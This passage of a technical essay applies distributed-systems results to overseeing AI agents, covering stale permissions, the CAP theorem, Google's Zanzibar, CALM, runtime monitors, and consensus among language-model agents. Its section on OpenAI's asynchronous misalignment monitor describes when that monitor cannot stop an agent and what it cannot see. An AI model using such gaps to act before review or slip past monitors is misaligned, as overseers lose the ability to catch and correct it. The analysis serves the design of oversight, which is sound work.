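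Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this drawback on a real database in September. In one of their 16 operations, an agent reads that a data snapshot passed validation and prepares to put it into use. Just before it does, somebody either updates an audit field, which is harmless, or marks the validation as failed. Both changes give the record a new version number, so a version check cannot distinguish them.

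| Check made with the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Do the facts that matter still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all scripted trials. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so readers can use the figures to compare the checks, but not to predict how often a company would see each outcome.

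Checking the facts that matter works best if the developer has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that were not on the list, including an expired approval and a file that another job had just started using. All five got past this check. The version check caught three of them because they changed the record itself. The version check is therefore safer when the list may be incomplete, although it blocks more legitimate work. A capable model could help find the missing conditions before anyone deploys the agent.

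The version number must also come from a reliable source. When the model supplied the number it had read, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe write. Nearly all of the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, a small model that often copied the number incorrectly. When the harness recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. A better model would copy the number correctly, but the harness can record it for any model with almost no overhead.

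Unsafe writes reached 9.1 per cent when the database checked everything except the authorisation, which the software had looked up in another system a moment earlier.

### The CAP theorem

Companies often keep copies of their permissions in several regions, for the same reasons that gateways keep their own copies. A withdrawal in one region has to reach the others, and the links between regions can break.

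In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. The initials give the CAP theorem its name. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002 under these definitions:

- Atomic consistency means that all reads and writes fit into a single order, as if each happened at one instant. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the value from that write or a later one.
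- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

The theorem states that, in an asynchronous network, no algorithm can implement a readable and writable data object that guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those where the network loses messages. An execution is fair if every machine keeps getting turns to act.

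The proof uses two copies of a permission, A and B. Suppose an algorithm does guarantee both properties. The permission starts as "granted", and the network loses every message between the copies.

1. In one run, nobody withdraws the permission. An agent makes a request at B. B must answer, and "granted" is the only correct answer.
2. In another run, an overseer withdraws the permission at A. Availability requires A to finish recording the withdrawal, even though no message reaches B. An agent then makes a request at B.
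3. B has received exactly the same information in both runs, so it gives the same answer, "granted".
4. In the run with the withdrawal, B's read started after the withdrawal had finished, so atomic consistency requires the answer "withdrawn". This contradicts step 3, so no such algorithm exists.

B could decline to answer, but that gives up availability. It could also treat every permission it cannot confirm as withdrawn, but then its answer would be wrong in the run where nobody withdrew anything.

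Gilbert and Lynch also prove that clocks do not remove the conflict. Even if every delivered message arrives within a known time, B cannot learn what a lost message contained. But clocks help when the network is working. Without them, B cannot distinguish a slow message from a lost one, so a service that always answers will sometimes give out-of-date answers even if every message eventually arrives. With clocks and a known limit on delays, the service can wait for the limit to pass and give out-of-date answers only after the network has lost a message. Gilbert and Lynch describe a protocol that does this and becomes consistent again within a set time after the link recovers.

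### Ninety seconds without a link

Suppose an overseer withdraws a permission in region A just as region B loses its connection for 90 seconds. Agents in B make five requests a second under that permission, or 450 during the outage. B must either refuse all 450 or risk allowing them under a withdrawn permission.

One compromise is bounded staleness, which lets B rely on its copy only until the copy reaches a set age. If the limit is 10 seconds and B last confirmed its copy just before the link failed, B will allow about 50 requests and refuse about 400. In general, with *r* requests a second, a break of *D* seconds and an age limit of *S* seconds, B allows about *r* × min(*S*, *D*) requests and refuses the rest.

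| Age limit | Requests allowed after the withdrawal | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None accepted without a current check | 0 | 450 |
| 10 seconds | About 50 | About 400 |
| 30 seconds | About 150 | About 300 |
| 90 seconds or more | 450 | 0 |

The best limit depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let *p* be the chance that somebody has withdrawn the permission, *a* the harm from wrongly allowing a request, and *b* the harm from wrongly refusing one. Allowing the request has lower expected harm when *p* × *a* is less than (1 − *p*) × *b*, or equivalently when *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong payment costs $500 and a wrong refusal costs $1, B should allow the payment only if the chance of a withdrawal is below about one in 500. A better model may estimate *p* more accurately, but it still cannot determine whether this particular permission is in force.

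As with a lease, late messages must not extend the limit, so B has to measure the age of its copy from when A confirmed it.

B can also hold the requests until the link recovers and then answer all 450 correctly. Some agents would wait a minute and a half, which may be acceptable for a refund. But nobody knows during the break how long it will last, and if the link never recovers, the agents never get an answer.

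### How Google checks permissions

Google's permission system, Zanzibar, decides who may see or change things in hundreds of the company's services, including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that it stores trillions of permissions and handles millions of requests a second, answering 95 per cent of them in under 10 milliseconds. It keeps copies of its data in more than 30 locations, so most checks can use a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date.

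Pang and colleagues designed Zanzibar to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the readers of a document and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against a copy from before his removal, Bob can read the new text. Zanzibar prevents this with a token, which its designers call a "zookie":

1. Alice removes Bob at noon, and Zanzibar records the time.
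2. Charlie saves the new text five seconds later. Drive asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may do so, and Zanzibar checks its latest data. If the answer is yes, it returns a token containing the time of that check, and Drive saves the token with the text.
3. Bob tries to open the document. Drive sends the token with its question, and Zanzibar has to answer from data at least as recent as the token. That data includes Bob's removal, so Zanzibar refuses.

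If nobody has changed the document since Bob's removal, Zanzibar may still use an older copy of the permissions and let Bob in for a short time. He then sees only text that he could have read before, so the delay does little harm. But when an agent makes a payment or deletes something under an old permission, it does new damage. The check in step 2 is a better guide for agents because it always uses the latest data. However, Google's services need not make that check in the same transaction as the change, so a withdrawal can still fall between the two unless the system also checks permission at commit time.

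The tokens also depend on accurate clocks. Different machines may handle Alice's removal and Charlie's edit, and the recorded times must show which came first. Zanzibar stores its data in Spanner, Google's global database, whose clocks give a range that should always contain the true time. Spanner waits until a change's recorded time has definitely passed before it completes the change. If the true time fell outside that range, Charlie's edit could get an earlier time than Alice's removal, and the token would no longer protect the new text.

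Very fresh answers take longer to get, but most checks don't need them. Requests with tokens more than ten seconds old are about a hundred times as common as requests with newer ones, and a copy in the same region can usually answer them. A request with a newer token often has to go to another region, and if the link is down, it has to wait or fail. A service that sends no token gets an answer from a reasonably recent copy, which may not include a particular withdrawal.

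Zanzibar's availability exceeded 99.999 per cent over three years. This is consistent with the CAP theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that every request gets an answer. At ten million queries a second, one failure in 100,000 would average 100 failures a second. Google runs its own network between data centres, with several independent cables to each, so partitions are rare. A company whose agents reach other firms over the public internet should not expect the same results.

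### Which side of a partition keeps working

Only five of Zanzibar's copies vote on changes, all in the central and eastern United States, close enough to exchange messages within 25 milliseconds. A change takes effect once three of the five have recorded it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so two sides of a partition can never approve conflicting changes. In the simplest version of such a scheme, each check also consults three of the five, so at least one of them will have the latest change.

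If a network partition separates three of the five voting copies from the other two, only the side with three can record a withdrawal or confirm that a permission is current. If the copies split into groups of two, two and one, no group can do either. This is true wherever the people involved are, so an overseer on the smaller side cannot withdraw a permission in the usual way, while agents on the larger side can keep using it.

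An operator can choose different group sizes. Suppose there are *N* copies, each withdrawal must reach *W* of them, and each check must consult *R*. Every check will find every completed withdrawal if *W* + *R* > *N*. With five copies, the choices include these:

| Copies that must record a withdrawal | Copies each check must consult | Effect of losing one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Agents keep working, but nobody can complete a withdrawal |
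| 3 | 3 | Withdrawals and checks both continue |
| 1 | 5 | The overseer can still withdraw permissions, but no agent can pass a check |

It makes sense to let any single copy record a withdrawal in an emergency stop, because a broken link then stops the agents and leaves the overseer in control. But this is safe only if withdrawals are final. If an overseer could restore the same permission, one copy might record the withdrawal while another recorded the renewal, and later checks could not reliably determine which came last. A renewed permission should therefore be a new entry with its own identifier, granted by a procedure that requires a majority.

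### Decisions that need no coordination

A final withdrawal is easy to handle because no later message can reverse it. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", generalizes this idea. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) calls a program *P* monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output. In symbols, if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*). The theorem states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the result does not depend on the order or timing of messages.

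Hellerstein illustrates the theorem with two routine jobs in computer systems. A machine that finds a deadlock, a circle of programs waiting for one another, can report it immediately, because more information can only reveal more circles. But before a machine deletes an object from memory because nothing refers to it, it must check with all the other machines, since any of them may hold a reference. This check is necessary even if the machine already has all the data, because it has no other way to confirm that nothing is missing.

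A gateway can refuse an agent as soon as it receives a final withdrawal of approval. But not having received one doesn't show that none was issued, because it may still be on its way. Allowing the agent to act therefore requires either coordination or accepting some risk that the approval has already been withdrawn.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable results and derives Gilbert and Lynch's theorem from it. Consistency and availability conflict only when a task fails an extended test of monotonicity. In one example, three voters hold an election and cannot change their votes. Once a candidate has two votes, any machine that has received both can announce the winner, because the third vote cannot change the result.

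An overseer can design approvals in the same way. If an action needs two approvals from three reviewers, and approvals are final, an agent that has two can act even if the third reviewer is unreachable. If any reviewer may veto the action, the agent must hear from all three. If reviewers may withdraw their approval, having received two approvals is no longer enough, because one may have since been withdrawn. Final approvals avoid coordination by preventing reviewers from changing their minds, which is reasonable for a $40 refund but not for a project that lasts a month.

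A shared limit can also be split into local ones. Suppose agents in two regions share a budget of $1,000 a day. Agents in one region can't tell on their own whether the total is still below the limit. If each region has its own $500, its agents can approve payments without checking with the other region, even during a network partition. The drawback is that they must refuse a $600 payment even if the other region has spent nothing.

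| Decision | Could news from elsewhere overturn it? | What a region without a link can do |
|---|---|---|
| Record an action or raise an alarm | No | Act at once |
| Refuse an agent after a final withdrawal | No | Refuse at once |
| Act on two of three final approvals | No | Act at once |
| Spend from the region's own budget | No | Act until the budget runs out |
| Act because nobody has objected | Yes | Wait, or accept the risk |
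| Act under a permission that an overseer may withdraw | Yes | Wait, refuse, or accept a limited age |
| Spend from a shared budget | Yes | Wait, or risk overspending |

Loose oversight is safe for the first four kinds of decision, because a late message cannot make them wrong. Copies can also merge their lists of final withdrawals in the background, in any order, because the lists only grow. All the copies must agree before deleting old entries, but they can do that overnight, when a delay affects nobody.

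For some of the remaining decisions, a compensating action like those in a saga may be easier than coordination. Hellerstein gives the example of an online shop that accepts an order without first confirming the stock everywhere. If the item has run out, the shop apologises and sends a coupon. An operator could similarly let an agent without a link make refundable bookings, and cancel them later if the permission turns out to have lapsed.

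## OpenAI's asynchronous monitor: what an outside watcher can detect and prevent

Cancelling a mistaken booking later helps only if someone notices the mistake. OpenAI watches for mistakes by agents running on its Astra models in ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and developers' own software, according to its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the monitor finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes this review as asynchronous, meaning that the agent keeps working without waiting for the result.

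### Three warnings to developers

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's drafts, and the agent requests the deletion of a folder that also contains signed contracts. The developer's harness carries out the request while the monitor is still reading it. OpenAI gives developers three warnings that apply here, and all of them follow from letting the agent carry on:

- An action may be complete before the monitor finds a concern. The harness doesn't need the monitor's verdict to delete the folder, and the deletion may take one second while the review takes fifteen.
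- Stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. A stop keeps the model from writing further steps, but it cannot restore contracts to the company's file server. If the harness had waited for the verdict, there would be nothing to restore.
- An alert may report that OpenAI has registered a block, but this does not confirm that execution has stopped. The harness may still be working through calls that it received before the block. If each call had to wait for a verdict, the harness would have no unreviewed calls left to run.

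A block can be registered without having taken effect, so OpenAI advises checking the harness's own records to find out whether the agent has stopped. OpenAI also warns that its alerts are not a complete history, so a developer who receives none cannot conclude that nothing went wrong.

The monitor can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses certain features that let OpenAI recognise a new request as part of an earlier conversation. Without them, requests through OpenAI's Responses API can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop. The monitor does not cover the Chat Completions API. OpenAI tells developers to keep using other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions, which requires a mechanism that holds those actions until someone decides.

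### The price of making the agent wait

Suppose an agent takes one action every 6 seconds, so a job of 600 actions takes an hour. Thirty of the actions are irreversible. The monitor needs 15 seconds to review an action, and a stop command takes another 3 seconds to reach the harness. These numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Delay to the job | What happens if the monitor recognises a bad action |
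|---|---|---|
| Hold every action until the review is done | 2 hours 30 minutes | The action never runs |
| Hold only the 30 irreversible actions | 7.5 minutes | An irreversible action never runs; a reversible one runs, with about three more, and someone has to undo the damage |
| Hold nothing | None | The action runs, with about three more, and some of the damage may be permanent |

An agent that takes *r* actions a second takes about *r*(*R* + *S*) more after a bad one, where *R* is the review time and *S* is the stopping time, both in seconds. If *S* were the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September, an agent that acts about once every six seconds would take about 1,500 more actions. A faster agent also does more damage before the stop. At ten times that speed, it would take about 30 more actions in the same 18 seconds.

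Holding only the irreversible actions is usually the best of the three choices. It adds little delay and lets the monitor catch up: if every review takes 15 seconds, by the time the monitor clears an irreversible action it has also finished reviewing everything the agent did before. As with Atomix, this depends on the developer labeling actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, and sending a confidential file to the wrong person is irreversible even if that person later deletes it.

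### What a monitor can enforce by halting an agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before a system takes it, and can only allow the step or halt the system. The answer is that all such rules are safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor sees only one run, so it has to judge that run without knowing what the system might have done instead.
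2. The monitor cannot see the future. If a run has broken the rule so far, the monitor cannot let it continue in the hope that a later step will put things right, because the system may stop before that step.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act.

A rule that fits these limits must forbid certain finite sequences of steps. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and halt it if it tries to send a message afterward.

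The rule that every customer who pays receives the service is a liveness property. A monitor can't tell from an unfinished run that the seller has broken the rule, because the seller may still deliver, and halting the seller would prevent delivery. The monitor can block every action except delivery once the seller has taken the money, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor can stop an agent from issuing a second refund, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets the first one.

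There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "Answer every customer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite failure, but halting the agent does not keep the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action that it could have prevented. For example, it can enforce a ban on logins for a set time after a failure because it can refuse the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time.

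By this test, OpenAI's monitor cannot enforce the rule that an agent never deletes contracts, because it can only observe a deletion that happens before the review ends. It can enforce the weaker rule that the model writes no further steps in a conversation once a block is in force. If the harness held each deletion until the review ended, the monitor could prevent the deletions it recognised as wrong.

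### A snapshot of two agents

A monitor that watches several agents receives information from them at different times. For example, if agents A and B must never edit the same customer's account at once, the monitor might check this with Chandy and Lamport's snapshot method, in which B records its state when it receives a marker from A.

| Time | Event | State recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A is editing and B is idle; A sends the marker | A: editing |
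| 10:00:01 | A finishes editing | |
| 10:00:02 | B starts editing | |
| 10:00:03 | The marker reaches B | B: editing |

The snapshot shows both agents editing at the same time, which never happened. A snapshot can also miss a real overlap. If A records that it is idle, and both agents then start and finish an edit before the marker reaches B, the snapshot shows both agents as idle.

Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could still have passed through the recorded state on its way from its state at the start of the snapshot to its state at the end. A sent B no message about finishing, so B could have started a little earlier, while A was still editing, and neither agent would have noticed a difference.

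This is enough to detect a stable condition, meaning one that stays true once it becomes true. Suppose two agents are each waiting for the other's reply, so neither can continue. If the snapshot shows this deadlock, the agents are still deadlocked when the snapshot finishes, because the system can reach its final state from the recorded one. If it shows no deadlock, there was none when the snapshot began, though one may have formed since. Neither conclusion holds for a temporary condition, such as two overlapping edits. The links must deliver messages in order and not lose any.

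Accurate clocks can help a monitor detect conditions that hold only briefly. If each agent's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the monitor can tell from their logs which of two events came first whenever the logged times differ by more than 2ε. The operator can also prevent overlaps with a lock on the account that only one agent can hold at a time, but the other agent then has to wait.

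### When several monitors judge together

A company may run several monitors in case one crashes, or because each can see only part of the system. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, studied monitors that communicate through shared memory and run at unpredictable speeds, and any number of which may crash. No monitor can wait for another, because a silent one may have crashed. Each monitor sees one piece of the system's state, and the state does not change while the monitors judge it. The monitors don't have to agree, but their combined opinions must distinguish correct states from incorrect ones.

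For some rules, a monitor needs more verdicts than "true" and "false". Suppose all agents that have reported must name the same leader, who must be one of them. Agent 1 names agent 2, which has not reported yet, so the reports break the rule. Agent 2 then names itself, and the reports satisfy the rule. Agent 3 names itself, and the reports break the rule again. A monitor that has seen only some of the reports cannot tell whether another report would reverse the verdict.

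Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that this rule needs three opinions. A monitor outputs "red" if agents name different leaders, "orange" if they agree but the leader has not reported, and "green" if they agree and the leader has reported. The state is correct if at least one monitor outputs green and none outputs red. Other rules need more opinions, but *n* + 1 are always enough for *n* monitors. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends this approach to systems that change over time, but the system has to wait for the monitors to finish before each change.

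Agents rarely wait like that. In *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) let the system keep running and assume it might behave in any way. They prove that monitors cannot check a rule that depends on the real-time order of different participants' actions, even with an infinite set of opinions.

Suppose agent B may publish a program only after agent A has finished a security check, and each agent has its own monitor. The monitors exchange information once before the two actions and once after. In one run, A finishes the check before B publishes, as the rule requires. In another, B breaks the rule by publishing before A starts the check. Each monitor sees only its own agent begin and complete one action, so neither can distinguish the two runs, and they give the same opinions in both.

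The proof assumes that the monitors have no clocks that would reveal the order and that the actions themselves don't reveal it either. An operator can change the second condition by having the check produce a receipt that B must present to publish, so that B cannot publish before the check.

Monitors can also give weaker verdicts:

- **Yes, no or maybe.** Like the software that certifies a withdrawn permission, a monitor may leave a case undecided. One that always answers "maybe" is never wrong, but it is useless.
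- **A limited number of false alarms.** In a correct run, each monitor raises only finitely many alarms. In an incorrect run, the alarms never end. This suits rules about what must eventually happen, but no single alarm is conclusive.
- **Predictive alarms.** Each agent announces an action before starting it, and reads the others' announcements after finishing. If A finishes the check and finds no announcement from B, B must publish later. Where the order is still unclear, the monitors may raise an alarm in a correct run, but only if the system could have produced an incorrect run that looks the same to them.

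Monitors can check atomic consistency, the guarantee in the CAP theorem, if they use predictive alarms. This adds two steps to every action, and an alarm shows that the system can go wrong but doesn't prove that it did this time.

Monitors may also fail. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many monitors must see each event for the working ones to reconstruct everything that happened. If up to *t* monitors may crash, *t* + 1 must see each event. If only *t* see it, they might all crash before reporting it, and the other monitors could not tell whether it had happened.

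If up to *t* monitors may give false reports, each event needs 2*t* + 1 witnesses. With only 2*t* witnesses, the faulty half might deny a real event, leaving *t* honest reports that look the same as *t* false reports of an event that never happened. To tolerate one faulty monitor, an operator needs two witnesses for every event if the monitor can only crash, and three if it can report falsely.

### What a better monitoring model improves

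A better model recognises more of the bad actions it reads. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor inside OpenAI flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees notice only some problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how many problems both they and the monitor missed.

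Better recognition also reduces false alarms, which can outnumber true ones because bad actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of the bad actions and 0.1 per cent of the good ones. In a million actions, it will flag 99 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones, so about one flag in eleven will be right. If a better model flags 0.01 per cent of the good actions, about half its flags will be right. Holding flagged actions for review will then block less useful work.

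A better monitoring model may also spot a bad action before the agent takes it, because OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning. In the earlier example, stopping the agent takes 18 seconds from the start of a review. The stop can arrive in time if the agent's reasoning reveals the plan to delete the contracts a minute before the deletion, but not if the agent forms the plan and carries it out within 6 seconds.

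The monitor can assess only the information it receives, however capable its model is. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "old". In one run, the folder contains only drafts. In another, somebody has moved the contracts there. If nothing in the conversation mentions the move, the monitor receives the same request in both runs. It can detect the difference only when the harness reports the result, which may never happen if the harness crashes first. A capable monitor might flag both requests and require the agent to list the folder's contents before deleting it. That would save the contracts if the deletion waits for the list.

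## Agents that must agree: consensus among language-model agents

A monitor that blocks an agent's bad actions does not ensure that several agents' work is compatible. Suppose several agents build a recipe app. One stores weights in grams, and another writes a shopping-list feature that treats them as ounces. Each agent's work is sensible on its own, but the app shows the wrong quantities because the agents never agreed on a unit.

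Better models may make mismatches between agents rarer, and some researchers conclude that designing ways for agents to coordinate is wasted effort. The 2026 essay *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* quotes their advice, "The best solution to agentic coordination is to just wait a few months," but argues that smarter agents will still be bound by the impossibility theorems of distributed computing.

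In the essay's model, a prompt *P*, such as "an app to track recipes", allows a set of acceptable programs, Φ(*P*). Each agent *i* writes a component φᵢ, and the team succeeds only if every φᵢ fits the same program φ in Φ(*P*). One agent's choice therefore restricts the others. For example, if the agent handling network connections picks a library that delivers its results later, the agent that joins the parts has to plan around that.

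On this view, the team faces a consensus problem, in which participants with different preferences must settle on one choice. The author has often seen agents fail to do this. One agent picks a design, another reverts it and picks a different one, and the cycle repeats.

### The FLP theorem

The essay relies mainly on the FLP theorem, by Fischer and colleagues. According to this theorem, no deterministic protocol in an asynchronous system can guarantee that the participants will ever reach a decision if even one of them may stop without warning.

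The other conditions are mostly lenient. Every message arrives exactly once, though perhaps late, and participants have unlimited memory. However, they have no synchronised clocks and can't tell a participant that has stopped from one that is slow. They choose between only two values, and all who decide must choose the same one. Both values must be possible outcomes, and only one participant needs to decide eventually.

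Suppose the three agents must choose grams or ounces by a deterministic protocol. If all three start out preferring the same unit, they must choose it.

1. Line up four starting positions, from "all prefer grams" to "all prefer ounces", changing one agent's preference at a time. If every start had only one possible outcome, two neighbours in the line would have different outcomes. Let the one agent whose preference differs stop before it sends anything. The other two see the same thing from either start and decide the same way, which is a contradiction. So from at least one start, both outcomes are possible.
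2. Take any moment when both outcomes are possible, and any message on its way to agent A. Suppose that delivering the message always settles the outcome, however long the network delays it. Then there must be two moments, a single step apart, where delivery at one settles on grams and delivery at the other settles on ounces.
3. If agent B took the step in between, the order makes no difference. A's message followed by B's step leaves the team in the same state as B's step followed by A's message, and one state cannot be settled on both units.
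4. If A took the step itself, let A fall silent just before it. The others must eventually decide without A, because it may have stopped. But A may only be slow. When it resumes, one order of its steps leads to a state settled on grams and the other to a state settled on ounces, although the others have already decided. This is also a contradiction.
5. So the network can always deliver the message at some moment that leaves both outcomes possible. It can do this for every message in turn, forever.

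In the resulting run, every message arrives and no agent ever stops, yet the team never decides. The possibility that an agent could stop is enough to cause this, because it means the others cannot wait for a silent agent.

FLP rules out any guarantee that a decision will ever come. The essay states the theorem slightly wrongly, as ruling out agreement "in bounded time". That result would be almost trivial, because if a message can take any amount of time, nobody can guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline even when nothing fails.

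In the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues, participants stay undecided forever only if delays fall in exactly the wrong places every time, so the result does not make endless indecision likely. Fischer and colleagues say their result does not make such problems unsolvable in practice, and they give a protocol that always finishes if more than half the participants are running at the start and none stops afterwards.

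### Does a coding team meet the conditions?

An agent left to itself is asynchronous, because it reads its messages only after it finishes reasoning or a tool call returns, and a faulty script may run forever. But a harness can end every model call and tool call after ten minutes and then show the agent its messages. With that limit in place, an agent that has been silent for half an hour has almost certainly failed, and the others can continue without it. The operator still needs a fence to stop an agent that was only slow from returning and overwriting shared files.

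A coordinator, such as a supervisor that accepts or rejects each agent's proposals, changes the problem more, because the agents only have to learn its decision rather than reach one together. The essay's objection is that once the supervisor has accepted one design, some of the work based on other designs is lost, which is a real loss but not a failure to agree.

A supervisor may stop, but the FLP proof counts a participant as faulty only if it stops permanently. A supervisor that always restarts eventually, with its earlier decisions saved on disk, is merely slow. The theorem therefore does not apply to a team that waits for it, though the team is idle until it restarts.

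Many choices can be made before the job starts. If the instructions include "store all weights in grams", the agents agree without exchanging messages. Fischer and colleagues have to exclude by stipulation the trivial protocol that always chooses the same value, because it would solve their problem, but a software team can use it. Agents need consensus only for choices that depend on what they discover as they work, such as which of two libraries is fast enough.

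The essay is right that coding agents can face a consensus problem, but FLP is a poor explanation for most of their trouble, because an agent that keeps reverting another agent's work has usually received all the relevant messages.

### Is a misreading a Byzantine fault?

The essay's other theorem concerns Byzantine participants, which may do anything, including lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that when messages are unsigned, *n* participants can agree despite *f* Byzantine ones if and only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. This holds even when message delays have a known limit.

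Three agents are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose a lead agent tells two workers, B and C, which unit to use. The lead tells B "grams", but C reports that the lead told it "ounces". Either C is lying or the lead gave the workers different orders. B cannot tell which, so it must use grams in case the lead is honest. By the same reasoning, if the lead tells C "ounces", C must use ounces whatever B reports. A lying lead can therefore make two honest workers use different units.

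With a third worker, each worker can compare what all three heard from the lead and take the majority. If one worker lies, its false report can't outvote the two true ones. If the lead lies, all three workers compare the same three reports, so they still reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues show that even approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time to within ten minutes, needs just as many participants.

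The essay gives the condition as *n* > 3*f* + 1, which would require five agents to tolerate one fault, but four are enough. Its next paragraph correctly says that agreement is impossible if more than (*n* − 1)/3 agents misunderstand the prompt. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about these algorithms is unusually prone to error.

The author thinks this theorem covers an agent that misunderstands a prompt, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) similarly classes weak but honest agents as "non-adversarial Byzantine". The definition permits this, but the proof needs a participant that tells different colleagues different things. An agent that takes "an app to track recipes" to mean a stock system for restaurants will normally tell everyone the same thing. If all the agents read the same complete list of posts and apply the same rule to it, they will reach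 the same conclusion however many of them misread the prompt. Signed messages have a similar effect when delays have a known limit, because a worker can prove what the lead told it. Lamport and colleagues show that the system can then tolerate any number of liars.

The whole team may then agree on the misreading. Voting helps only if most agents understood the prompt, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

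An ambiguous prompt may therefore mislead almost every agent at once, and adding agents won't bring the share of faulty agents below a third. The author's conclusion that smarter agents cannot solve this seems only half right, because a better model misreads clear prompts less often. When the prompt doesn't settle the matter, the information is missing, but a good model can notice this and ask the user.

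### Tossing a coin to escape FLP

FLP applies only to deterministic protocols. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that participants who toss coins can reach agreement with probability 1 in an asynchronous system, as long as more than half of them keep running. With five agents, of which up to two may stop, each round works like this:

1. Every agent sends its current choice to all five, itself included, and waits for three choices to arrive.
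2. If all three name the same unit, the agent proposes that unit to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for three of these second messages.
3. If all three propose grams, the agent decides on grams. If only one or two do, it switches to grams for the next round. If all three are blank, it tosses a coin for its next choice.

Two units can't each have three supporters among five agents, so all the proposals in a round are for the same unit. If one agent sees three proposals for grams, any other agent's three messages must include at least one of those proposals. Every other agent still running therefore takes grams into the next round, and they all decide on it there. A bad coin toss here can add another round but never causes a wrong decision, unlike a coin toss over a timed-out payment.

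An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. If all five agents toss coins, the coins all match once in 16 rounds on average, and the chance of no match in 100 rounds is about 0.16 per cent. With 20 agents, they match once in 524,288 rounds on average. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it stays constant if the number of faulty agents is at most proportional to the square root of the total.

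### Copies of one model

The randomness in language models' outputs may not be enough to give a team of them this escape, because a model's choices can be far more predictable than coin flips. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. One player should choose each side half the time, so two independent copies of the same model in that role should agree half the time. Copies of Qwen3.8 27B that reasoned before choosing agreed 99 per cent of the time. With an outside source of random numbers, they agreed 50 to 61 per cent of the time. Copies of Gemma 4 31B with the same source still agreed in over 90 per cent of decisions in two of the three games.

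Identical choices would help Ben-Or's protocol, because the agents are trying to match, but it would be a problem if each agent's "toss" followed from its own history. An agent that has argued for grams may choose grams every time, while another always chooses ounces. The protocol is then deterministic in practice, and FLP applies again. The harness can easily prevent this by tossing the coin with the computer's random number generator.

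Similarity between agents is directly harmful when they must choose differently, for example to avoid editing the same file. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), two agents with identical prompts completed none of the tasks that required different targets when the researchers turned off the models' randomness. Labelling one agent the leader and the other the follower made no difference. Adding randomness separated the agents on some steps but made them worse at tasks where they had to pick the same target. Having one agent predict the other's choice doesn't help either, because a copy of the same model reaches the same conclusion. Mixing models may help. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs told to give different answers gave matching answers 27 per cent of the time when both agents were copies of one model, and 8 per cent when the researchers paired models at random.

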